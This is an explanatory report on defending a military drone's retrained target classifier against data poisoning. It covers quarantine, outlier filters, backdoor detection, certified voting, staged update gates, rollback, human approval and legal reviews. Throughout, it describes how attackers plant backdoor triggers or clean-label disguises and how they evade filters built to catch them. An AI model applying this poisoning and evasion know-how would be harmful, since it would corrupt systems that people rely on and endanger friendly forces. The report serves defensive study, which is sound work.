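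Quarantine means keeping a recording out of training until someone has confirmed what it shows. The information sheet suggests that sites such as Wikipedia could do something similar by freezing edits until reviewers have examined them, then releasing a copy of the site for others to train on. This counters attackers who make their changes just before a scheduled copy is made. By one estimate in the sheet, they could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia that way. Human reviewers may still miss subtle changes that look valid, according to the sheet.

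A drone's model can't learn about a new disguise while the footage is in quarantine, and some outcomes take years to establish or never become known. Quarantine can also unbalance the data. A disguised truck that opens fire reveals within minutes that it is hostile, while a friendly truck that drives out of view stays unconfirmed until someone matches the footage to movement records. If engineers release each recording as soon as its confirmation arrives, the hostile ones will enter training first. It would be safer to release hostile recordings only together with friendly ones from the same period and area.

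### Removing outliers

An outlier filter removes examples that look unlike the rest of their class, on the assumption that poisoned examples are rare and unusual. The NSA recommends this kind of anomaly detection and advises cleaning the data before every training run.

A simple filter measures how far an example lies from its class average in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, and removes anything more than 3 away. Suppose a share p of the recordings labelled "hostile" show the friendly marking. Counting the marking as 1 if present and 0 if absent, those recordings lie at this distance from the average:

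distance = √((1 − p) / p)

If 5 of 1,000 hostile recordings show the marking, the distance is about 14 and the filter removes all five. If 100 do, the distance is exactly 3 and the filter keeps them all. The filter therefore lets the enemy's disguises through once they are common enough to do serious damage. Until then it protects friendly vehicles, but only by keeping every example of the disguise out of training.

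The filter can also delete valid recordings of unusual friendly vehicles. If an ally's new vehicle has a feature that no other friendly vehicle has, and appears in 6 of 1,000 friendly recordings, the distance is about 13. The filter would delete all six recordings, even though the system needs examples of this vehicle most. Real filters use many features at once, but any filter that treats rarity as a sign of poisoning has this problem to some degree.

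Attackers can also adapt to a filter, for instance by supplying examples that stay just within its limits. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that defences based on cleaning the data often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against attacks designed to evade them. A filter's success against earlier attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an enemy who has studied it.

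### Testing each example on trusted data

Engineers can test a new example by training the model with and without it, comparing the two versions on a small set of trusted recordings, and rejecting the example if it makes the results worse. Nelson and colleagues proposed such a check for the spam filter SpamBayes. It caught attack emails stuffed with dictionary words but missed those aimed at a single future message, because the trusted mail contained nothing like that message.

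The same problem occurs in the two-feature drone model. Suppose the trusted set contains 100 ordinary friendly trucks and 10 disguised enemies. At the start, the model misses all 10 enemies. After five updates on a correctly labelled disguised enemy, it reports all 10 and still reports none of the friendly trucks, so the new example passes the check. But the model now also reports captured tanks that the drone's own side has repainted, an error the check misses because the trusted set contains no such tanks.

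The check also works only if a single example has a measurable effect. In a large network it usually doesn't, and retraining the network for every new recording would be far too slow, so engineers would have to test recordings in groups. A few bad recordings could then pass in a group that is helpful overall.

### Separating backdoors from honest change

A filter for field data has to distinguish poisoned data from drift, the ordinary change in conditions that makes retraining necessary. NSA's rule of thumb is that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. In war, a filter that follows this rule could reject valid data after an ally repaints its whole fleet in a week, and accept poisoned data from an enemy that changes its disguise gradually.

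In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) tried to identify inputs containing a backdoor's trigger before they could enter the next training set. They assumed the worst case, in which the model already contains the backdoor. The US Army Research Office and the intelligence agencies' research arm funded the work.

Their first experiment used a network that classified internet traffic as harmless or malicious. The attacker placed a trigger in 5% of the harmless training samples without changing their labels, and the network learned to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless traffic. In the eight poisoned models they studied, malicious traffic with the trigger passed as harmless 77% to 86% of the time. To represent drift, the researchers left one program's traffic out of each model's training data.

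The filter replaces more and more of an input's most important features with values from malicious traffic and measures how much the model's score changes. If the model classifies a sample as harmless mainly because of the trigger, disrupting the trigger should change the score sharply. In one model, with 100 features replaced, the average score changed by about 225% for samples with the trigger, about 150% for Gmail traffic, which was not in the model's training data, and 25% to 75% for types of traffic that were.

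The method also picked out samples with the trigger when the unfamiliar traffic came from Tinba, a malware family, but it couldn't tell that traffic from familiar traffic. A second experiment, on Android apps, gave the same ranking, with poisoned samples changing most and drifting ones second. Two older tools did worse. One of them, DUBIOUS, caught 96% of the poisoned traffic samples but made errors on 32% of all samples, mostly by flagging harmless ones. Its error rate rose to 72% on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic.

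These results are promising, but Yudin and colleagues call them preliminary and report no test against an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could look for a trigger that survives the damage, perhaps one repeated in many parts of the input.

A disguised truck has no hidden trigger, but engineers can try the same kind of test on the two-feature model by erasing the friendly marking. The disguised enemy's score changes by 200%, from −2 to 2, while an ordinary friendly vehicle's changes by 100%, from −4 to 0. The filter would therefore flag the disguised truck. It would also flag the captured tank that the drone's own side repainted, because its features are identical. If the engineers removed both recordings, they would lose a correct example of the disguise and the friendly example that should balance it.

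### Training that limits the damage

Robust training is meant to limit the influence of bad examples that reach the training data. One version caps the correction that any single example can cause. Differentially private training, which researchers developed to protect people's personal data, combines such a cap with random noise. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes research that derives guarantees against poisoning from this method.

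In the two-feature model, the largest corrections come from examples whose labels contradict the model's current predictions. Engineers could limit these corrections by capping the error used in each update at 0.2.

| Illustration | No cap | Error capped at 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Updates on a mislabelled friendly vehicle before such vehicles cross the 80% threshold | 9 | 27 |
| Updates on a disguised enemy before the model reports it as hostile | 5 | 12 |
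| Friendly vehicles needed to cancel a disguised enemy's first correction | 49 | 11 |

The cap slows sabotage and makes friendly examples more effective, but it also delays learning about a real disguise, because the model can't distinguish surprising examples that are true from those that are false. An enemy who keeps supplying examples will eventually get past the cap.

Adversarial training is also a form of robust training, but it treats the label of each original example as correct. If an analyst has labelled a friendly truck "hostile", adversarial training generates altered versions of that example and trains the model to classify them all as hostile. The model then misclassifies a wider range of similar inputs than it would after ordinary training.

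It can still help against correctly labelled poison with faint alterations, which change an image much less than a coat of paint would. It did so in Fowl and colleagues' experiment, probably because the training covered alterations of the same size.

### Voting by separately trained models

None of the defences described so far is guaranteed to work. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given input, no attack below a certain size can change the system's answer. Rose and Oprea call voting the most popular way to obtain such a proof against poisoning. Levine and Feizi published the standard version in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020).

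The engineers divide the training recordings among, say, 50 groups. They use a fixed formula that assigns each recording to a group based only on its contents, so adding one recording never moves another. They then train a separate model on each group, and all 50 models vote on every new vehicle. Because each recording is used to train only one model, adding or removing a recording can change at most one vote.

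Suppose 40 models vote "friendly" and 10 vote "hostile". Each vote the attacker switches from "friendly" to "hostile" cuts the lead of 30 by two. After 14 changes the count is at worst 26 to 24, so the answer is still "friendly". A fifteenth change can tie the vote at 25 to 25, so the guarantee covers 15 changes if ties count as "friendly" and 14 if they count as "hostile".

certified size = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

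Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Levine and Feizi count altering or relabelling an existing recording as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different group. A guarantee of 14 changes therefore covers only 7 altered or relabelled recordings.

The proof also works backwards from data that may be corrupted, which matters because engineers never see the clean data. If the vote is 40 to 10 after training on a field log, and the enemy contributed no more than 14 of the recordings, the vote would have gone the same way without those recordings. Engineers still have to estimate the enemy's contribution separately, because the proof doesn't provide it.

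In the table, the certified size is the largest number of insertions or removals at which at least half of the test pictures are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Task | Training pictures | Models | Certified size | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
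| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 1,000 | None | 44.52% |

More models allow a larger lead in the vote, but each one learns from fewer pictures and makes more mistakes. This trade-off is worthwhile for handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, but it soon stops being worthwhile for photographs, where fewer than half of the answers are right with 1,000 models, even without an attack. Vehicles filmed from a drone are probably closer to the photographs. A certified size of 9 in a set of 50,000 pictures would cover very little footage.

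Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the loss of accuracy on a harder task, with 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model was right 52.53% of the time, 3 voting models 35.92% and 16 voting models 18.29%. The loss was much smaller when a model only had to include the right class among its best 100 guesses, so accuracy might fall less on a task with two classes, though the experiment didn't include one.

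### What voting stops in practice

Voting often withstands more poisoned examples than the proof covers, because one bad example rarely changes a model's vote. Wang and Feizi put a black square in some training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label, then measured how often adding the square to new pictures produced that label. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70.27% of the time against a single model and 22.51% against 16 voting models. With 384 poisoned pictures, the rates were 98.27% and 97.25%, so voting gave almost no protection.

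Dividing the data reduces the number of poisoned examples in each group but leaves their share about the same. The 32 poisoned pictures come to about 2 per model, and the 384 to about 24. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that, in language models, the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share.

Voting helped more in a test on a small language model. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated 10% of the preference data, which teach a model what kind of answer people favour. In one case, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against a vote of 20 models. The researchers used an existing attack, so the result doesn't show how well voting would resist one designed to defeat it.

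If an attacker can change only labels, guarantees can cover far more corrupted examples. Every model can then learn what the pictures look like from the whole archive, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi certified robustness to 392 label changes on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, with 89.02% accuracy. This would help against a saboteur in the labelling office, but it gives no guarantee against disguised trucks because it assumes that all the pictures are trustworthy.

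Mohgaonkar and colleagues improved on this by calculating how many changed labels it takes to alter each model's vote, where the older proof assumes that one is enough. For one type of very wide network, they certified 219 label changes with only 10 models, compared with 173 with 1,000 models. Their proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks and, like the older one, covers only labels. Rose and Oprea's method certifies combinations of changes, such as altered pictures together with altered labels, but it needs a limit on the attack, which nobody can set with confidence for an enemy who can alter objects with paint.

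Three features of field data would weaken the guarantee for a drone:

- Video produces many recordings of one vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a truck in view for one second could reach 30 of the 50 models. Engineers could avoid this by assigning each whole encounter to a single group, so that 14 changes would mean 14 encounters. They would need a provenance record that reliably shows which frames belong together.
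- Rare friendly vehicles suffer from the division. If the archive holds six recordings of an ally's new vehicle, at least 44 of the 50 models will never have seen one. They may confidently outvote the few that have.
- The models must not share a source of poison. If all 50 start from the same public network and that network contains a backdoor, they could all respond to the same trigger.

Repeated updates also make defence harder. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose and Lessard (2025) point out that most certificates assume an attacker who acts once, before training, but that an attacker who watches an online learner and reacts to it can be much more powerful.

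### Friendly examples to match the disguise

A correctly labelled picture of a disguised enemy is hard to filter out because the file is genuine and more checkers would only confirm the label. Yudin and colleagues similarly observe that clean-label attacks in general are more likely to escape anomaly detection than attacks with wrong labels. The picture becomes harmful only when the training set lacks friendly vehicles that look similar, which inspecting the picture alone cannot reveal. Discarding it would protect friendly vehicles but leave the drone unable to recognise the disguise.

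NSA suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, and warns that this works only if those examples are few. For the drone, the kind of data matters as well as the amount. Thousands of examples of ordinary friendly trucks would keep the drone from learning to treat the friendly marking as a sign of hostility, but they would do much less to protect a captured enemy tank repainted with that marking, because none of the trucks has an enemy hull.

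If the model can't distinguish disguised enemies from the army's own captured tanks, the hostile probability it learns for both depends only on their proportions in the log. If the log has 20 recordings of disguised enemies, six recordings of captured tanks would be enough to bring that probability below the 80% threshold. The drone would then stop reporting the captured tanks, but it would also miss the disguised enemies. Engineers would still have to reweight the recordings if the proportions in the log differ from those in the field.

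The army can make friendly examples itself, unlike the rest of the archive. A unit can fly the drone over its own trucks and captured tanks, in the disputed paint, at the same angles and times of day as the enemy footage. It knows every label in advance, and the enemy has no influence over what the camera records. The unit has to repeat the work whenever the disguise changes, and it needs access to the vehicles, but an ally's tanks may be hundreds of miles away.

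## How can an update be tested, limited and undone?

Filtering and extra friendly examples make a harmful update less likely, but engineers can't tell from the training data alone how the new model will treat a friendly truck, so they have to test the model itself. An update gate does this in steps, giving the new model a little more influence at each one. Engineers freeze the old model, test the new one on stored pictures, run it on live footage while nobody acts on its output, and release it to a few drones before the whole fleet. At every step they keep the ability to restore the old model. This sequence combines common software practice with proposals from military writers, and the numbers below are illustrations unless sourced.

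### The frozen model and the protected pictures

Engineers freeze the old model by storing an exact copy of its weights, its decision threshold and the software that prepares its pictures. Without the old threshold, nobody could later tell whether a rise in false reports came from the new weights or from a changed threshold.

Comparing each update only with the version before it can miss a gradual rise in errors. If a test accepts any model whose false-hostile rate is at most 5% higher than its predecessor's, 50 updates can all pass while the rate rises more than elevenfold. Engineers therefore also need a fixed limit, or a much older version to compare against.

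The test pictures should show friendly vehicles that no version has trained on, and someone other than the training team should keep them. They should come from the army's own flights, because the enemy has influenced the field archive. In an article for Small Wars Journal, Ruzic recommends that such tests cover vehicles from NATO and non-NATO partners, as well as captured and repurposed equipment. He would also test with degraded or spoofed sensors and with communications cut, so that the system has to work from stale data. The set should also include damaged vehicles, since a truck with missing panels or a tank under tow has an unfamiliar outline. Ruzic concedes that such a collection is slow and expensive to build. His article is an opinion piece without experiments, but the two-feature model gives his advice some support, because a harmful update in that model passed a check against a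 trusted set without captured tanks.

Engineers then compare errors by group. Suppose the old and new versions each misreport 4 of 3,000 pictures of friendly vehicles. The old version's errors are scattered, but the new version's all involve an ally's new vehicle, which appears in only six pictures. The new version misreports that vehicle two times out of three, even though the total number of errors is the same.

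It also helps to run each picture through both versions and count the new errors and the corrections. Suppose the new version misreports five friendly vehicles that the old one got right, and corrects none of the old errors. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, and the chance that all five would be new errors is only 1 in 32, so even five pictures out of thousands can be a good reason to stop the update.

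### How many friendly vehicles must pass

An army might require a false-hostile rate below 0.1%, meaning that the model labels fewer than one in 1,000 friendly vehicles as hostile. A model with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of classifying n independent friendly vehicles correctly. If passing the test requires classifying every vehicle correctly, 95% confidence requires an n large enough that this model would pass no more than 5% of the time.

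0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 friendly vehicles must therefore pass without a single error. Smaller tests prove much less.

| Independent friendly cases, no errors | False-hostile rate that the test rules out at 95% confidence |
|---:|---:|
| 6 | Above 39% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |

The first row is the ally's new vehicle. Even if all six pictures of it pass, the test can't rule out an error rate above one in three for that type. An army that wanted the 0.1% assurance for each of ten types would need 30,000 cases in total.

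The cases also have to be independent. A drone filming at 30 frames a second collects 3,000 frames of one parked truck in 100 seconds, but they provide little information about any other truck. Frames of different vehicles in different places and weather provide much more.

Frequent updates weaken the test. Suppose engineers produce 50 successive versions, about one a week for a year, and each has a true rate of exactly 0.1%. Each should fail, but has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

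1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

On average, two or three of the 50 will pass. Engineers run the same risk in an afternoon if they keep retraining with slightly different settings until one version passes.

A stricter test can compensate. With about 6,900 cases and no errors allowed, the chance that any of the 50 passes falls to 5%. But good models can fail too. A model with a true error rate of 0.02%, one-fifth of the limit, would fail the 3,000-case test 45% of the time and the 6,900-case test 75% of the time. For a single update, allowing one error in about 4,750 cases gives the same 95% confidence and would let the good model pass about 75% of the time, but it requires more pictures than the 3,000-case test.

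The 92% figure also depends on testing every update with new pictures. At 3,000 pictures per update, that requires 150,000 independent cases a year, so an army would probably reuse its test set. Because successive versions resemble one another, if one passes by luck, later ones may pass by luck on the same pictures. Engineers who keep whatever passes will also gradually fit their models to the test. Updating less often is the simplest remedy, though it leaves the drone vulnerable to new disguises for longer.

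### Triggers that the test never contains

A test of this kind measures the average error on vehicles like those in the test set, but a backdoor makes the error depend on a pattern that the set may not contain. Suppose a symbol on the roof makes the model report any friendly vehicle as hostile, and 1 friendly vehicle in 100,000 happens to carry something similar. A random test of 3,000 vehicles has about a 3% chance of including such a vehicle. The model could pass with no errors and still report every friendly vehicle with the symbol as hostile. The pattern may not stay rare, because an enemy who can put it on friendly vehicles, or who chose something that they will later carry, controls how often it appears.

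Someone therefore has to look for problems deliberately, and Ruzic proposes red teams, groups that attack their own side's system to find its weaknesses. They would consist of data scientists, operational planners, allied liaison officers and electronic warfare specialists, and would try spoofed sensors, poisoned training data and vehicles that mimic another side's appearance. He insists that they must have the authority to block a deployment. At present, he writes, a programme manager can acknowledge a red team's findings, declare the risk acceptable and field the system anyway.

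The power to block an update is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since a commander who has waited weeks for one will find most risks acceptable. But that power doesn't help if the team misses the flaw. Software can paste twenty symbols in ten positions and five colours, a total of 1,000 combinations, onto stored pictures overnight, but the team would find nothing if the enemy used a symbol outside those twenty.

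### Live footage and a few drones

A new version that passes the stored tests can run on live footage alongside the old one, in what engineers often call shadow mode. Operators see only the old model's reports, while the new model's output is logged separately and not acted on. If the two versions see 10,000 vehicles in a week and disagree about 50, analysts can investigate all 50. The method won't reveal errors that both versions make. It also can't show how the new model would influence its own future training data, because the drone still follows the vehicles that the old model reports.

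The next step is to release the update to a few drones. Suppose a fleet has 40 drones, each drone sees 100 friendly vehicles a day, and the new model has a false-hostile rate of 1%. If all 40 received the update at once, they would produce about 40 false reports on the first day. Two drones would produce about two, with an 87% chance of at least one. Rarer faults take longer to appear. The two drones would need 15 days to see 3,000 friendly vehicles, and the count would be useful only if somebody recognised each false report as false. The trial drones should also fly where there are allied and unusual vehicles, not over the quietest depot.

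All of this depends on monitoring after release, which developers can't always promise. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the 10 projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage such monitoring, but they are a non-binding memo, and the office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample is tiny and some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show how many systems in the field are unmonitored.

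### A tested way back

Rollback means returning to the frozen version. A drone should carry both the old and new versions, because it cannot dependably download the old one over a jammed radio link. Other software may also have changed since the version was frozen, so the only convincing check is a rehearsal in which the unit switches a drone back, runs the protected pictures and confirms that the results match the stored ones.

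Ruzic is more concerned with who may suspend an AI system in the theatre of operations. He wants armies to settle this in advance, along with how units will continue the mission by hand and preserve the records. Battalion and brigade commanders would know beforehand when they could switch the system off. Otherwise, he expects them either to do nothing while the failures spread or to give up a useful system too quickly. He also wants logs that nobody can alter, so that investigators can work out whether the model, a sensor or a procedure was at fault.

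If a withdrawn version has already labelled friendly trucks "hostile" in the training archive, the next version will learn from those labels even if engineers have restored the old weights. Engineers have to quarantine everything the withdrawn version labelled, so they need a record of which version was running. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires similar records for software that developers write with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test the software. The reported rules don't cover retrained classifiers, but the same kind of record would work for them.

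After a rollback, the old model will miss the disguised trucks again. If both versions started from the same public network and that network contains a backdoor, the old model contains it too.

Someone has to notice that errors are recurring before anyone orders a rollback. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which drones kill civilians because a regional clothing pattern, seen from one angle, confuses the model. This happens in several platoons, but each commander sees an isolated accident, and the drones keep flying for a month. Kwik argues that with shared reports, the other platoons and headquarters would have noticed the problem much sooner.

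Kwik accepts three responses from commanders: grounding the drone, flying it only after other surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, or keeping it for defence where no civilians are present. He rejects a fourth, in which a commander keeps flying as long as nobody is wearing distinctive clothing, because nobody has yet confirmed that the clothing is the cause. The drone's operators could make the same mistake if, after two false reports about trucks in the disputed paint, they protected only trucks with that paint when the real cause was the camera angle.

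### Safeguards that do not learn from the same data

An update can't corrupt a safeguard that isn't trained on the footage, such as a transponder or position reports. A simpler safeguard is a restricted area that commanders mark on a map, where the drone may not attack regardless of its model's output. This works only if the drone can determine its own position and someone updates the map as friendly units move. An enemy that learns where the area is can also shelter inside it.

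A second sensor such as radar also helps, provided its model was not trained on labels from the camera's model. If it was, agreement between the two models adds almost no evidence that they are right.

Safeguards work best together when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the model misclassifies 100 of 10,000 friendly vehicles, and 500 of the 10,000 have no working position report. If the two faults are unrelated, about 5 of the 100 misclassified vehicles will also lack a report. But suppose 400 of the 500 vehicles without reports belong to one allied unit that lacks compatible radios, and the training set contains hardly any pictures of them, so they account for 80 of the 100 misclassified vehicles. About 80 vehicles then lack both protections, although each safeguard fails as often as before.

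Protections can share other causes of failure. Jamming can block both transponder replies and position reports. Dust can hide a marking from both the camera and a person watching its video. Several protections can also fail on the same day without enemy action, as happened when the Tornado was lost.

A safeguard can also stop an attack but leave the model's error in the training data. If a position report prevents a strike on a friendly truck but the log still records the model's answer, the next training set will label the truck "hostile". Engineers should also record that the report contradicted the model, because the archive lacks examples of friendly vehicles that the model misidentified and a radio identified correctly.

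### Human approval

A person who approves each attack is often not an independent check on the model, because they see little beyond its report and the picture that misled it. At a hearing of a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that she doubts someone supervising several systems can recognise a wrong recommendation in time. In many cases, she said, the person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it.

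Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends, makes this worse. Suppose the drones send an operator 100 false reports about friendly vehicles. If the operator examines every report and recognises 90% of the errors, 10 get through. If the operator accepts 70 without looking and examines the other 30 with the same accuracy, 73 get through. An update may increase the problem, because operators learn which errors a model tends to make. A crew that has learned to doubt the old version's reports about muddy trucks has no such experience with the new version.

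Ruzic suggests showing operators how far they can trust the model's confidence, when the sensors last updated, and how long ago anyone checked the training data against current conditions. He would also train operators in exercises where the AI makes plausible but wrong recommendations. The exercises look more promising than the display, because a margin of error calculated from corrupted data could be narrow and wrong, which would make the operator more confident. The display would be most useful if it showed evidence that the model didn't produce, such as the nearest friendly position report.

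Even the safeguard of human approval may weaken. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. An attack that would otherwise wait for a person's approval would then go ahead unless someone objected in time, so a distracted operator would not stop it. A Pentagon official told NDTV that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

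### When an update needs a new weapons review

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States is not a party, but its own policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. These reviews take time, but an update may be needed within hours.

*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute post by the US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the sensors of an autonomous targeting system no longer recognise the tanks as military targets. Engineers respond with a software update, and the question is whether the update needs a new legal review.

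Under the Army's rules, the original legal opinion lapses if soldiers alter an in-service system so much that its purpose or expected effects are substantially different. The updated system is still meant to detect tanks, so its purpose is the same, but its effects are harder to judge. If the model has learned that a vehicle covered in tyres is a tank, it may report a civilian lorry carrying tyres to a garage, or a friendly vehicle whose crew has also covered it in tyres. A lawyer can't tell this from a description of the update. The group-by-group test results would help, so there is good reason to do the technical test before the legal review.

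McKee and Colclough ask the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new review. They also propose faster review procedures. Lawyers in the unit could write preliminary reviews, or headquarters could approve the base system and let the theatre command review modifications. A streamlined board could put urgent cases first, using software to help sort them.

An update gate fits best with central approval of the base system and local approval of changes. Headquarters could approve a range of updates in advance, such as those that add no new type of target and keep the false-hostile rate on the protected pictures under a fixed limit. Any update outside that range would go back to headquarters. The danger is that the local lawyer, who works beside the commander, may feel pressure to approve an update the commander wants urgently.

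Legal approval is no substitute for the gate. American reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. None of these questions directly concerns how often the weapon hits friendly forces.

Directive 3000.09, the main Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, adds a review by senior officials, with some exceptions. Kwik quotes a clause from the 2023 version that requires new reviews for a variant of an approved system if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside what the officials approved. The variant then needs one senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The clause could apply on two grounds, because tyres on tanks are an enemy countermeasure and retraining may count as a change to the algorithm. If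 it does apply, completing two senior reviews within a few hours would be very difficult. It might not apply if the original approval already anticipated disguises and routine retraining.

That wording may not last. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Military Times still cited the 2023 version on 16 September, after the 3 September deadline, but that is only weak evidence that no new text was in force. Anyone applying the clause to a real update would need to check the latest version first.

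It is also unclear which software counts as a weapon. The drone's classifier might only advise a person, and Kwik notes that lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review covers such tools. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. On that view, an update to the classifier could need a review even if the drone carried no explosives.

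### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Some legal scholars would allow a weapon to learn in use only to the extent that lawyers can predict the results. Each review would cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. A new review would be needed if learning changed the kind or degree of danger to civilians, but not if the weapon learned to pursue the same goal more efficiently without raising the risk of unlawful behaviour. Engineers would have to build limits into the learning process to keep the weapon's behaviour within what the lawyers had forecast.

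It is hard to predict how a batch of enemy footage will change the drone's model. In the two-feature model, five updates on one correctly labelled disguised enemy vehicle raised a friendly vehicle's hostile probability from 1.8% to 17%, although the goal of finding enemy vehicles had not changed. Engineers could call that better performance, because the model now caught the disguise. A limit on updates would therefore have to apply to measured errors on friendly and civilian vehicles. Batch retraining makes this possible, because engineers can test each version before installing it and reject any that exceeds the limit. A weapon that learned during flight would have to run the test on board or stop learning.

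In Kwik's invented drone case, the model had a flaw from the start, and the army discovered it only by using the model. A rule that requires a new review after a modification would not apply, because the model never changed. Kwik therefore wants reviews to remain provisional and continue after deployment, with the army actively collecting data instead of waiting for complaints. New knowledge about an unchanged system could be enough to restrict or withdraw its approval.

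Limits on learning can stop a harmful update to a retrained classifier before anyone uses it, but they won't expose a wrong rule that the model learned before deployment. Kwik's method can expose that rule, but only after the first failures have happened. He acknowledges that formal reviews would probably take longer than the month in his example, so he adds quick decisions by commanders in the field. He also presents continued review as a recommendation rather than existing law, and accepts that it would burden states with few resources.

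Kwik's paper concerns civilian deaths, but its reasoning also applies to friendly fire. This part of the gate has the same weakness as the rest, because it works only if somebody learns that the victims were not enemies. Kwik cites research showing that American assessments after attacks are often slow and incomplete, and focus mostly on whether the strike achieved its military aim. Such an assessment could record a destroyed friendly truck as a success.

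### The price of waiting

Delaying an update can also kill people. Suppose a new model would catch 18 disguised enemy trucks a week that the old one misses, and testing it takes a week. Suppose also that one update in ten is bad and would lead to attacks on 20 friendly vehicles a week, and that the test catches 80% of bad updates. A commander who considers a fratricide four times as bad as a missed enemy, as the threshold of 0.8 assumes, can compare the harm from waiting for the test with the harm from skipping it.

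cost of testing = 18 missed enemies

benefit of testing = 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 × 4 = 6.4 missed enemies for each week that a bad update would stay in use

The test is worthwhile if a bad update would otherwise remain in use for about 20 days or more. If a fratricide is 99 times as bad as a missed enemy, that threshold falls to less than a day. Although quick rollback can't undo the deaths of crews already killed, it therefore reduces the need for long tests, but only if the army notices its mistakes quickly.

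Ruzic argues that testing does not slow an army down at all, because a few weeks of tests prevent the months of suspended operations that would follow an attack on an ally. This is plausible for a new system, which an army fields once, but less convincing for a weekly update. He gives no estimate of how often an untested update would go wrong, or how much damage the enemy would do while an update was being tested.

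American policy has recently given more weight to the risk of delay. On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of use, and lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The department's statement, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that this ban applies only if the configuration is also the same.

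The memo doesn't cover the drone in the running example, but similar rules for targeting models would create a problem when a model is retrained. The retrained model runs on the same hardware for the same purpose, so an official could call it the same system. Its false-hostile rate may have changed, but only a new test would reveal the "material change" that justifies testing. Treating every new set of weights as a new configuration would avoid this problem. The memo's interim and time-limited approvals are easier to adapt, since an approval limited to two drones and two weeks is a form of staged release.

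Retraining is less urgent if a commander first responds to a new disguise by instructing crews. The commander can tell every crew within minutes that enemy tanks now carry tyres, or that any truck in a certain paint needs a radio check before anyone fires. Tired crews will apply such an instruction unevenly, and it won't help a drone that chooses targets alone. But it doesn't change the model's weights, and the commander can cancel it on the day the enemy stops using the disguise.
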